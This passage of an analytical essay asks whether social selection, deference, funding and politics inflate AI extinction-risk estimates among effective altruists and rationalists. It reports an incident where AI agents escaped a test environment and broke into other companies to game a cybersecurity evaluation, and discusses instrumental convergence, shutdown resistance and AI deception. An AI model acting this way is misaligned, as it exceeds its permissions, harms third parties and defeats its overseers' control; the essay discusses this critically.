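Members also leave. If the seven members at 1% and half of those at 10% left the community in the table, its mean would rise from 35% to 42%. Doubters can feel uncomfortable among believers. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, a sceptic's article in Tech Policy Press, describes conferences where believers made doubt feel like a failure of imagination, technical knowledge, or even empathy. It also calls the people there well-meaning experts, not frauds.

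People who leave the effective altruist and rationalist communities, or never join, seldom write down why. A biologist who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to spend two years on a detailed rebuttal, and is unlikely to get funding for one. Well-known critics often argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which has no bearing on how likely extinction is. So readers who listen only to people who have thought hard about strange futures will hear mostly from those who considered the subject worth their time.

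### Arguments that nobody looked for

The arguments members hear can be selected too. An ordinary way to form an opinion is to add up the arguments one knows on each side, weighing each by its strength. Hanson (2022) argues in *Argument Selection Bias* that this goes wrong if more people have looked for arguments on one side than on the other. Suppose there are ten equally good arguments for a claim and ten against it, and a community has found nine of those for it and three of those against. An honest member who weighs all twelve will come out strongly in favour.

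The forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote in a 2023 essay that he distrusts high estimates of AI risk partly because a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that AI was dangerous, while no community had put comparable effort into arguments that it wasn't. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects*, adds that members don't seem to realise how qualitative their arguments are. An experiment can correct a physicist who has a one-sided collection of arguments, but no experiment can test claims about human extinction.

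Some of the most careful criticism of the usual case for worrying about AI has come from inside the community. Katja Grace of AI Impacts went through its weak points in an interview, Filan (2021), *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. People in the field often told her that AI would move quickly from mediocre human ability to far beyond it, as it had in narrower tasks, but she found that chess programs had taken about 50 years to get from amateur to superhuman level. She also doubted that greater intelligence reliably brings power, because clever people whom others don't trust often do badly, and an AI with no allies might have the same problem. Filan, the interviewer, replied that the better comparison was between people and dogs, and that dogs are easy to trick.

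Unwelcome arguments can also go unanswered, even inside the communities. Grace's group published evidence against the idea that AI progress would suddenly jump. When Filan asked why nobody who believed in such jumps had written a reply, Grace said she didn't know of any. She thought some people had perhaps changed their minds a little, but probably not much.

Grace did get an answer to her next attempt, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which listed the holes she saw in the argument. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied point by point in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, arguing that existing work already dealt with her objections or that slight changes to the argument removed them. We would expect such a reply if the objections were bad, but also if the community simply had long practice at answering objections. A later list that Grace helped to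 write, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, also included counterarguments, and one commenter found them so weak that he doubted whether good critics had been consulted. An insider who writes the sceptics' case may not know their best points.

The sceptics may not know them either. *Bad arguments as evidence* describes a hypothetical world in which people often see God but expect nobody to believe them if they say so. They talk about the evolution of the eye instead, so listeners hear only poor arguments from strangely confident people. Similarly, an engineer who has spent ten years watching AI systems fail may have good grounds for doubting that they will take over the world, yet say only that we can switch them off. Refuting that argument does not refute her grounds. The same goes for a safety researcher whose real evidence is a hundred small surprises in the laboratory.

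The same argument applies to people who aren't worried. Scott Alexander warns in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) that everyone is biased, so anyone can accuse anyone else of bias. People who thought AI would be a disaster may have chosen not to become AI researchers, which would leave the profession less worried than the people who considered joining it. Selection explains how the two communities could be worried without good reason, but we need other evidence to estimate how much of their worry it accounts for.

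### Field's survey of 111 experts

The case for learning is that people who know less about AI safety worry less. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 answers. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that was funding his work. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

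Respondents said how well they knew several ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the five statements most closely related to each other.

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
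| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two and to want more advanced AI soon. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People in the opposing cluster, who see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to have drives for self-preservation and thought their colleagues should be concerned.

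The best-known finding is about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals. A system built to cure malaria and one built to win at chess would both do better with more computers and fail if switched off, so gathering resources and resisting shutdown would help with either goal. Of the experts surveyed, 21% said they knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it. Experts who knew the idea less well were more likely to think the risks overstated. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, or ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the other experts.

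Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. But worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety than unworried people do. Knowing what herd immunity is probably does affect doctors' opinion of vaccines, whereas teaching an astronomer what a natal chart is wouldn't convert him to astrology. A correlation between vocabulary and belief doesn't show which case AI safety resembles.

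The correlation is also weak. It is −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A handful of safety researchers could have produced all of it. Field's percentages fit a total of 86 people who stated their profession, and the fractions in the safety researchers' scores fit a group of seven. Suppose 18 of the 86 know the concept well, including all seven safety researchers. Suppose too that everyone else averages 3.27 on the statement about overstated risks, whether or not they know it. The 18 would then average 2.61. With a standard deviation of 1.19, the correlation would be

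$$-\frac{3.27 - 2.61}{1.19} \times \sqrt{0.21 \times 0.79} \approx -0.23.$$

The calculation treats familiarity as yes or no, while Field used five levels, so the exact match is partly luck. But his result is close to what we would see if knowing the concept made no difference to anyone outside AI safety.

About half the survey's respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, although most barely knew the term for this idea. Safety researchers agreed only slightly more than academics did, but the two groups differed far more over whether we could turn such a system off. The most worried respondents knew somewhat less about machine learning, so a sceptic could use the survey to argue that worry comes from ignorance of how AI systems work.

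### Changing minds by reading

If people are sceptical because they don't know the arguments, reading the arguments should make them more worried. To test this, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read in under five minutes. In one, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, explains why researchers fear misaligned AI. Another came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, and a third was Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies. The control was a magazine article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI.

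Respondents rated the nine statements again after reading. They had become slightly more concerned, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance, and the control passage had about the same effect as the warnings. Only 87 people completed this step, roughly 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change. Five minutes of reading also can't be expected to have the effect of years of it. Still, the passages were assigned at random, so the result doesn't depend on who chooses to read such warnings, and it doesn't support the idea that one good article would make sceptics worry. Field takes the result as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion that scepticism comes from unfamiliarity.

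Conversation gives people more time to object. Field reports that Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 and presented the standard arguments to them, and that the experts still had objections. They preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical writing, so some may have been objecting to who made the arguments as much as to the arguments themselves. Field used a language model to extract the most common objections from 42 of the transcripts, and based his nine statements on them.

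AI Impacts' much larger 2023 survey supports the same conclusion. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar answers to those who had thought about it little. If learning about the risk made people more worried, or if worried people chose to think about it more, the researchers who had thought about it most should have been more worried. Neither effect can be very strong among ordinary AI researchers.

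If arguments change people's views so little, their starting points matter a great deal. The researcher Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) thinks that some people in effect start with a probability near 50% that AI will kill everyone and ask for evidence that it won't, while others, including him, start with a low probability and need arguments to raise it. Neither side has strong enough evidence to overcome this difference.

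Garfinkel also suggests why the communities came to worry most about AI rather than, say, climate change. When people first hear of a possible threat to humanity, they might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance. For most threats, learning more would then lower that estimate. Climate science has tested models and a historical record, so people can become less worried about extinction from warming. With AI they have analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that may not resemble future ones, so their estimate stays at 10%. That is reasonable if, for example, a full understanding of the threat would have a 90% chance of showing that there was no danger and a 10% chance of showing that catastrophe was certain. But the communities could end up most worried about AI because it is the hardest risk to study, even if it isn't the largest.

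### People who came round later

Neither community recruited only people already afraid of AI. Many effective altruists came to work on poverty, and many rationalists came through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Fans of that story may share a temperament, but they hadn't come to discuss extinction. Karnofsky turned down Yudkowsky's institute before he made AI a priority. Members like these must have become worried after they joined, though they may have been persuaded by evidence or simply by their friends.

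Researchers could ask members what probability of technological catastrophe they gave before joining and what they give now. People misremember their old opinions, so it would be better to question newcomers and then question the same people again each year. Respondents to the EA Survey have given AI risk steadily higher priority, but this doesn't show how much individual members changed their minds, because some of the rise may come from new members replacing old ones.

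Changes among people who stayed in the same job are more informative. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, Shah, who by then worked at Google's AI laboratory, said that many colleagues had come to feel that human-level AI might be near and had become more receptive to arguments about risk. Those arguments had been available for years, but the technology had changed. Shah enjoyed this as a vindication, so he isn't a neutral witness, and being receptive to the arguments doesn't mean thinking a catastrophe is likely. But selection can't easily explain the shift, because the same people changed their views.

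The most famous people to change their minds about the danger of AI are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the work behind modern AI. Both said in 2023 that recent progress had made them far more worried. Neither built his career around effective altruism or LessWrong, and neither's reputation depended on the danger being real.

Famous converts are a biased sample, because researchers who saw the same progress and stayed calm made no headlines. Choosing the group before looking at its opinions partly corrects for this. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio became very worried, while Field cites LeCun as putting the risk at effectively zero. The communities' critics would have predicted less worry than this, but three people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

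Hinton's and Bengio's warnings also don't count as two independent discoveries. The two have known each other for decades and have written about the danger together. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made the main argument, that a capable system with the wrong goals would resist human control, long before 2023. Hinton's and Bengio's judgement still gives an outsider a reason to take that argument seriously.

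### The employees' letter

In July 2026 a much larger group of insiders signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." It had 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, all from people at companies that build advanced AI models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signers see a real risk that AI, once it automates AI research, will improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

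These people can see models that the public can't, so they may well have learnt something outsiders don't know. But the letter is weaker evidence about extinction than the number of names suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who strongly supports it, notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asks only for preparation, not for a slowdown now, and avoids spelling out the threat to human survival. He thinks this was deliberate and wise, because it let people with different views sign. Someone who gives catastrophe a 2% chance could therefore sign as readily as someone who gives it 50%.

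The signers weren't spread evenly among the companies. Mowshowitz reproduces a count that compares early signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and its laboratory DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely to sign as Google's. Anthropic has older ties to effective altruism and presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so it probably attracts people who already worry. Its chief executive signed too, which made signing easy for his staff. Several of the signers Mowshowitz quotes, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, work on safety at other companies, so we learn little from their signatures that we didn't know from their choice of job.

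The low percentages also don't show that employees who didn't sign opposed the letter. The staff numbers include salespeople and lawyers, and many employees may never have received an invitation to sign. The list includes senior people whose main job is to make AI more capable, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find. He, at least, seems to have changed his mind because of what he saw at work.

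Many signers may also have been reacting to one event. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that the world might have to pace AI development. He had already written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but the breach seems to have affected him in a way that the argument had not.

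A thousand people who change their minds after the same incident count as far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. But they would be responding to evidence, which an outsider can examine without having to trust them. Leaving out everyone from Anthropic still leaves nearly 600 of the first day's names, and also removing safety staff elsewhere would probably leave several hundred. It is hard to believe that all of them already feared AI when they started working on it. Their signatures support the view that losing control of AI is a real danger, but don't show whether its probability is closer to the median AI researcher's 10% or the Summit guests' 25%.

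## Do group pressure, money and status push the estimates up?

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" share offices, news and often friends. Effective altruists and rationalists have even closer ties, since many of them live with other members, work for them or take grants from them. Any of those ties could raise a member's estimate of the danger even if she learned nothing about AI from it. Such pressure probably raises the estimates somewhat, but most of the evidence is testimony, and nobody has measured by how much.

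### How a group drifts

Like-minded people tend to reach more extreme views after talking together, a tendency psychologists call group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie demonstrated it in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They gathered small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder groups had moved left and the Colorado Springs groups right, even in their anonymous answers. The members of each group also disagreed less with one another.

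Psychologists usually give two explanations. The first is that people want to look good to the rest of the group, so those who find they are less committed than average become more committed. The second is that a group that leans one way will mention more arguments on that side, so each member hears some that are new to her. The second explanation doesn't require any pressure, because members are learning from the arguments they hear, although those arguments are a lopsided sample.

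If polarisation explained the communities' estimates, the members who talk about AI most should give estimates that are high and close together. The estimates from the Summit on Existential Security were high but far apart. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, a sixfold difference in odds, although many of the guests had been reading one another's essays for years. Discussion may still have moved the whole range upwards, but strong pressure to agree would surely have narrowed it.

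The New Republic describes the same mechanism more harshly, arguing that an insular group of effective altruists can come to see almost anything as rational if its members spend long enough talking among themselves. Its example is Sam Bankman-Fried's apparent idea of buying the island nation of Nauru as a bunker for a select few. One man's plan is weak evidence of how discussion affected everyone else's probability estimates.

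Departures can have the same effect as discussion. In a 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky compared a group losing members to a gas that physicists cool by letting the fastest atoms escape. After a setback such as a failed prophecy, the members with the most doubts leave first. This raises the average conviction of the group even if nobody has become more convinced. Those who stay also have fewer doubters to restrain them in arguments, so their views may then become more extreme. Yudkowsky concluded that groups should be very slow to expel dissenters.

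The collapse of FTX in November 2022 hurt effective altruism, and involvement fell for a time. This may have raised the average concern about AI among the remaining members, if the doubters were the ones who left. The effect is hard to tell, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, which would have raised concern anyway, and AI's rating in the EA Survey had already been climbing for years. The political attacks of autumn 2026 might also have driven people away, but Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement was "on an up" and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October. However, his job gives him a reason to sound optimistic, and conference attendance counts only people who stayed.

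### Deference and double-counting

Nobody can check every argument about AI personally, so members sensibly give weight to people who have studied the subject for longer. But their estimates can then mislead anyone who counts them as independent opinions. Suppose Ann studies the question and puts the risk at 30%. Ben's own reading suggests 5%, but he respects Ann, so he averages the two and says 17.5%. Cat's own reading also suggests 5%. She averages that with the mean of Ann's and Ben's estimates and gets about 14%. An outsider sees three people who all put the risk at 14% or more, although two of them would have said 5% if nobody had told them Ann's number.

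If Ann had said 0.1%, Ben and Cat would have said about 3%. Deference pulls estimates towards those of whoever spoke first or has the most admirers, so it can lower them as well as raise them. The people who spoke early in these communities included Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe very likely, but also Ord, who said 10%, and Carlsmith, who said 5%.

Statisticians have a formula for how much a shared source costs a crowd. Suppose that $n$ people make errors of the same typical size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is $\rho$, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they all make the same mistake. Averaging their answers is then only as good as averaging the answers of

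$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. For the 59 Summit guests, a correlation of 0.1 gives about nine independent opinions, and a correlation of 0.5 gives two. At 0.5, even a million guests would be worth no more than two. Nobody knows the real correlation for estimates of AI risk. It can't be zero for superforecasters either, since the 88 in the 2022 tournament worked in teams and had learnt many of the same forecasting habits.

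A larger $\rho$ means that the guests' average is less reliable, but it doesn't show whether their median of 25% is too high or too low. Most people believe that smoking causes cancer because somebody told them, and they are right. As we saw, an outsider who learns that the crowd had one source should move back towards her own estimate. If that estimate was 50%, she should become more worried.

Someone who spends a year trying to refute Bostrom's argument and fails adds some support to it that someone who only repeats it does not. A survey would record both as people who got the idea from Bostrom.

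### What insiders report

Members themselves worry about deference. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments for AI risk but still come to believe the conclusions. It also concedes that people might do useful work without their own view of why AI safety matters. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with safety researchers between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own view of the world as far as possible, without deferring to others, presumably because researchers sometimes defer. But that may be hard for people who have read the same forum for ten years, since they may not know which of their opinions are their own.

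Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the New York conference, told AFP that he had found it "a little bit off-putting" when AI became a major cause in effective altruism, but that he now thinks he was totally wrong. He may have heard better arguments or got used to his friends' opinion, and he might not be able to tell which.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a study by academics outside the field, argues that recruiting people and producing claims reinforce each other. It examines four areas where the field does both: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Its example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risk, and reads safety papers on the same forums in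 the evenings. By then she has met the case for AI risk in a book, a club, a website and an office, and may feel that four separate sources have confirmed it.

This is a good description of how $\rho$ could become large. But the study doesn't compare members' estimates before and after they entered the culture it describes. Much of the pattern would also fit a medical student, who gets her textbooks, friends, career advice and employer from one profession.

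Medical papers, however, have to pass review by strangers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and so lost academia's baggage but perhaps also some of its strengths. One of those strengths is review by referees who don't take the subject seriously and have to explain why in writing.

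### Who pays for doubt?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp gave the best-known account of pressure on dissenters. When they released *Democratising Risk* in December 2021, they wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost friends and collaborators over the paper. Senior scholars had told them in private that criticising the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified. They argued that the fear did harm either way, because a scholar who expects to lose her grant will keep quiet even if the funder would have renewed it.

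This is testimony from two people about one paper, which criticized the field's values and methods more than anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction. Members also read and debated the complaint at length on the movement's own website, which suggests that the community can tolerate criticism. But we wouldn't hear from people who decided not to write criticism. The worry about funding also seems reasonable, since one funder provided about half of the money that Moore traced through the movement in 2025.

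Grant-makers will find it easiest to fund people who think the danger is serious and that work on it can help, so the highest estimates aren't the easiest to fund. There is little reason to pay a safety researcher who concludes that the risk is one in a million, and almost as little to pay one who concludes that disaster is certain, because she couldn't prevent it. If funding distorts estimates, we would expect it to leave fewer very low and very high ones and many between 5% and 50%, which is roughly where the Summit guests' estimates fall. But people who sincerely hold estimates in that range are also the most likely to choose this work, so the pattern doesn't show whether money caused it.

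Some funders have offered money for arguments that the risk is lower than they estimate. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AI at 15%, assuming that human-level AI arrived by 2070. It offered $1.5 million for arguments that moved its estimate below 3% or above 75%, and $500,000 for smaller shifts. FTX collapsed before the fund could award the main prizes. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 with $225,000 in prizes. All six winning essays gave some reason to think that advanced AI was less dangerous or further off. One argued that investors in financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another put the chance that AI systems would by default learn to deceive their makers below 1%. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the 2022 forecasting tournament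 that produced the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

A group that only wanted its beliefs confirmed would not have spent its money on these prizes. Still, insiders judged the essays and made clear that they didn't accept every conclusion they had rewarded. A one-off prize of $50,000 is also much less than a believer can earn in salary over twenty years.

### The money trail

These questions became political in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on the early training that makes large models capable. In a post, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 170 million views, according to DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB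 of Effective Altruism material*. Prospect reports that Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC this was "not unreasonable".

To a television viewer, this looked like three experts agreeing. But Hubinger had worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, before he joined Anthropic, so his view was hardly new. Coxon's post gives no probability, and "could" is compatible with a 1% chance. Prospect faults journalists for asking too little about where such claims come from and for assuming that the people who make the technology know best.

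DataRepublican, a blogger hostile to effective altruism, describes how right-wing commentators suspected a campaign, "followed the money" to non-profit groups and found effective altruism behind many of the people who wanted a slowdown. Within days the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, a senior defence official, calling the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he also wrote that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had said climate change would end the world. That is nearly the reverse of what effective altruists think, since they generally rank climate change below AI.

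The theory behind the campaign predated it. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a few donors linked to effective altruism. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks argued that this money had changed public opinion, citing the fact that 83% of people in China but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

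There is little doubt that the money exists and is concentrated. This supports the suspicion that many of these organisations count as one voice. It doesn't support the comparison with China, because China differs from America in many ways besides Moskovitz's donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the concerns the donors paid to publicise. Polls support his claim. In 2024, after years of such spending, only 9% of British adults named AI when asked what might cause human extinction.

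Funding also doesn't show whether the money or the belief came first. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, then gave some of it to work on a danger he already believed in. The same applies to the Horizon Institute's placements, which the Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Such placements help explain why officials hear about AI risk so often, and officials should discount the repetition, but the placements have no bearing on whether the first warning they heard was right.

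A memo that circulated in the White House that month went further. AFP calls it a White House memo, but *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. The memo accuses effective altruism of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and people who may never exist over the living, and it dwells on abortion and veganism. Most of these are disagreements about what matters, and a reader who finds concern for shrimp absurd has no reason to change her estimate of what AI will do. Only one charge in the published extracts concerns how the belief arose, which is that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline". That is largely fair as history, although Hinton, among others, came to the same conclusion in a different way.

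### Is it a plot to sell AI?

Other critics call the warnings a business strategy. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the conservative broadcaster Erickson argues that Anthropic is burning cash as it prepares to sell shares to the public, and wants the government to freeze its competitors before free models catch up. Sacks had earlier accused the company's side of the debate of "regulatory capture", which means getting the state to write rules that keep rivals out.

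Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders who give these warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. In October 2013, Dario Amodei debated Yudkowsky and others about how to handle the risk of superintelligence. He didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already talking about getting AI developers to cooperate so that a race wouldn't compromise safety. Alexander adds that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried. He has no figures that compare the two groups directly, and he counts Hinton as unaffiliated although Hinton worked for Google until 2023. But to refute the claim that the warnings are a corporate plot, he only needs evidence that many people with no AI products to sell are worried, and AI Impacts' survey of mostly academic researchers provides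 it.

The 2013 transcript is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says, but also evidence that he learned the argument in the company of Yudkowsky. Anyone who uses it to clear him of the corporate plot therefore can't also count him as an independent witness to the danger. Amodei has other close ties to the movement. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, was once his roommate and is now married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and that Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic.

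An executive who honestly fears AI can still easily come to believe that the safest policy is one that suits his firm. That would be a reason to scrutinize the rules Anthropic asks for, but it gives us little reason to revise an estimate that he already took seriously before he had a firm.

### Is it a cult?

The philosopher Émile Torres, once a believer in longtermism and now among its harshest critics, calls effective altruism a dangerous cult. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, recalls that William MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to get rich in order to give to charity, and accuses MacAskill and others of spreading the myth that Bankman-Fried lived modestly. MacAskill's book on longtermism had a publicity budget of up to $10 million, and an organisation he co-founded spent $18.5 million on a grand house in Oxfordshire for conferences.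 Torres says most members learnt about the house only from Torres's own complaint.

Most of this concerns conduct. Duncan connects it to belief more directly, saying that the rationalists' history of abuse and salvation stories matters because former members now ask the public to trust them about AI. That is reasonable where they are asking for trust. When a safety researcher reports what she saw inside a company, for example, her honesty and that of her friends matter a great deal. But readers can judge a published argument on its merits, whoever makes it. They can only partly judge a probability such as 25% this way, because the person who states it can publish her reasons but not the judgement she used to weigh them.

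A cult can damage its members' beliefs by forbidding them to contradict its leader, punishing doubt, and isolating them from people who think otherwise. Small groups within the rationalist community have done some of these things, but the movement as a whole doesn't fit this description well. Only 35% of respondents to the EA Survey called AI a top priority, and the Summit's guests gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten, in front of the organisers. Many members think Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic and say so on the website he founded.

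The movement's defenders, too, often argue from its conduct. Adelstein joked to Roytburg that he would like to see the cult that saves 50,000 lives a year. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the movement, replied to the administration in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that GiveWell's recommended charities had received over $2.6 billion and would save an estimated 340,000 lives. These are good reasons to think well of effective altruists, but they are no better as evidence about AI than the house in Oxfordshire.

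### Pressure in the other direction

People at AI companies mostly have a financial incentive not to sound alarmed, because their shares are worth more if the companies grow quickly and governments leave them alone. Alexander's examples are people who acted against that incentive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably lost millions too. Their sacrifices show that they believe what they say, but people with such extreme views are also the most likely to leave, so we learn less from them about colleagues who privately put the chance at 10% and keep their shares. Hinton resigned from Google partly to speak more freely, so he evidently felt that his job limited what he could say.

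Sceptics also have a stake in the answer. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is negligible, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, and Sacks invests in technology. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the administration fears a slowdown would help China and hurt a stock market that AI shares have lifted. Dismissing the opinion of everyone with a stake would exclude almost everyone with an informed view of AI.

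Sounding alarmist about AI has become a liability in Washington. Curi and Caputo report that White House officials advised against a meeting between Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, because Amodei was "a little too weird", and that the attacks worry investors ahead of Anthropic's share sale. This counts against the theory that predicting doom is good marketing. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, which summarises a Washington Post article, reports that Sacks called METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, too close to Anthropic to be independent. Soon afterwards Anthropic announced an outside evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture. Sacks was right to ask whether an evaluator shares friends and funders with the company it evaluates, but a consultancy that hopes for more of the company's business also has a reason to please it.

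The attacks also make the communities harder to study. Daniela Amodei has said of effective altruism that she doesn't "identify with that terminology", and her brother says he isn't a member. If people with reputations to protect stop using the label, a survey that asks people whether they are effective altruists will find a smaller and more committed group than it would have a few years ago. That group might well give higher estimates of the risk, even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

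## Which errors of reasoning does each side find in the other?

People with no social or financial stake in the debate can still misjudge the danger of AI, because people make predictable mistakes about probabilities and large numbers. Those who worry about AI accuse everyone else of ignoring a danger they have never experienced. Sceptics accuse the worried of mistaking a gripping story for a likely one. Both accusations draw on the same research in psychology, and Yudkowsky made an early version of each.

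### Why people might worry too little

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reviewed psychologists' findings on biases, which are errors that most people make in the same direction. He wanted to know how each bias would affect someone's judgement about the end of the world.

One of these errors is scope neglect, a failure to care more about a problem when it is bigger. Researchers told three groups of people that migrating birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds, and asked how large a tax rise they would accept to pay for nets. The first group heard that 2,000 birds died each year, the second 20,000 and the third 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The most widely accepted explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and the picture doesn't change with the number. In another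 study that Yudkowsky describes, researchers multiplied the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water by 600, and people offered only four times as much to remove it.

Yudkowsky thinks that people reason strangely about death tolls larger than those of any disaster in recorded history. The idea of extinction seems to put them into a "different mode of thinking", in which someone who would never hurt a child says that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

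Scope neglect, though, affects how much people care about something, not how likely they think it is. A person could give extinction the right probability and still care far too little about it. Scope neglect may therefore help explain why voters who call extinction likely don't base their votes on it, but it is not a reason to raise an estimate of the probability from 1% to 10%.

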